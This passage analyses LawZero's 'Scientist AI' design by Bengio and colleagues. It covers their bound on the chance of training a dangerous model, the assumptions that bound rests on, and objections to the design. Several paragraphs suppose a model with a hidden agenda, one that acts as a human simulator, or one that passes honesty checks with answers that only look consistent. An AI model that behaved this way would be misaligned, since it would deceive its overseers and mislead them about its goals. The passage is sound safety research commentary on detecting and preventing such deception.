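The safety argument concerns models that would cause a specified serious harm, even with a filter that blocks answers it judges too risky. Bengio and colleagues prove that

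chance of getting a dangerous model ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R and C are small, but the theorem doesn't establish how small.

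The two arguments rest on several assumptions, including these:

- At least one causal model that the system can represent is correct.
- The data reveal enough about real causes, and nobody has selected them to mislead.
- The developers can sort the data into facts and claims with few errors. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this step but no finished method.
- Facts about the world usually explain what people say better than patterns in their speech do.
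- Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning in subjects where the data contain almost nothing but claims.
- Training brings the model close to the posterior on the questions people ask.
- The causal mechanisms that operated in the past will also operate in the future.

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the argument a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

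### Objections to Scientist AI

"It is true that X" might come to mean "informed people would agree that X", which would make the model a human simulator after all. The risk is greatest in subjects such as history and psychology, which have few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden fact has to fit measurements, translations and the claims of people who disagree with one another, and that a distorted meaning would make the model's account of this evidence more complicated. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by rewording or translating statements.

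Those tests are themselves consistency checks, so a model could pass them with answers that only look consistent. A stronger test would use facts that the experimenters know but that everyone quoted in the training data got wrong. If the data also contained measurements pointing to the right answer, an honest model's answers should contradict what those people said.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Whether the main theorem defeats this design depends on the training objective. The theorem concerns training in which an honest system and a simulator score equally well, while Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the posterior can satisfy perfectly, including on questions about hidden facts. With such an objective, a simulator could tie with an honest model only if the simulator's answers matched the posterior. It is not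 yet known whether developers can build such an objective from the data they have.

The model might also hold information that it can't express as a statement, which is why Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the design does not completely solve ELK. He added that the original problem assumed hidden variables without names, whereas this model's would be English sentences that people could ask about. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only by showing up in the model's explanations or by causing a coordinated pattern of errors, which training would penalise. This is reasonable for large, planned deceptions, but a single false explanation of a checkout failure needs no such pattern, and the safety argument explicitly excludes honest mistakes.

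Another objection is that a model that only reads data can't learn causes, because several causal graphs may fit the same observations. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio, he raised the related worry that a model that can't run experiments would be less capable. Bengio replied that the data can include records of what people and other AI systems did and what happened next. The model could also estimate which experiment would be most informative, and a separate system with safety checks could then decide what to do.

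Records of past experiments answer much of this objection, since a model can learn from an intervention that somebody else made, but the drug trial shows that they don't answer all of it. Bengio and colleagues note that their causal models can't determine whether an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds or the reverse. That ambiguity is harmless, but the ambiguity about the drug matters to anyone deciding whether to take it again.

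Bengio plans to start with small models and with further training of existing ones, and to measure whether the models become less deceptive without losing ability. The mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch with the new method, so researchers would have to test whether an existing model is honest after this further training by asking it questions whose answers they already know.
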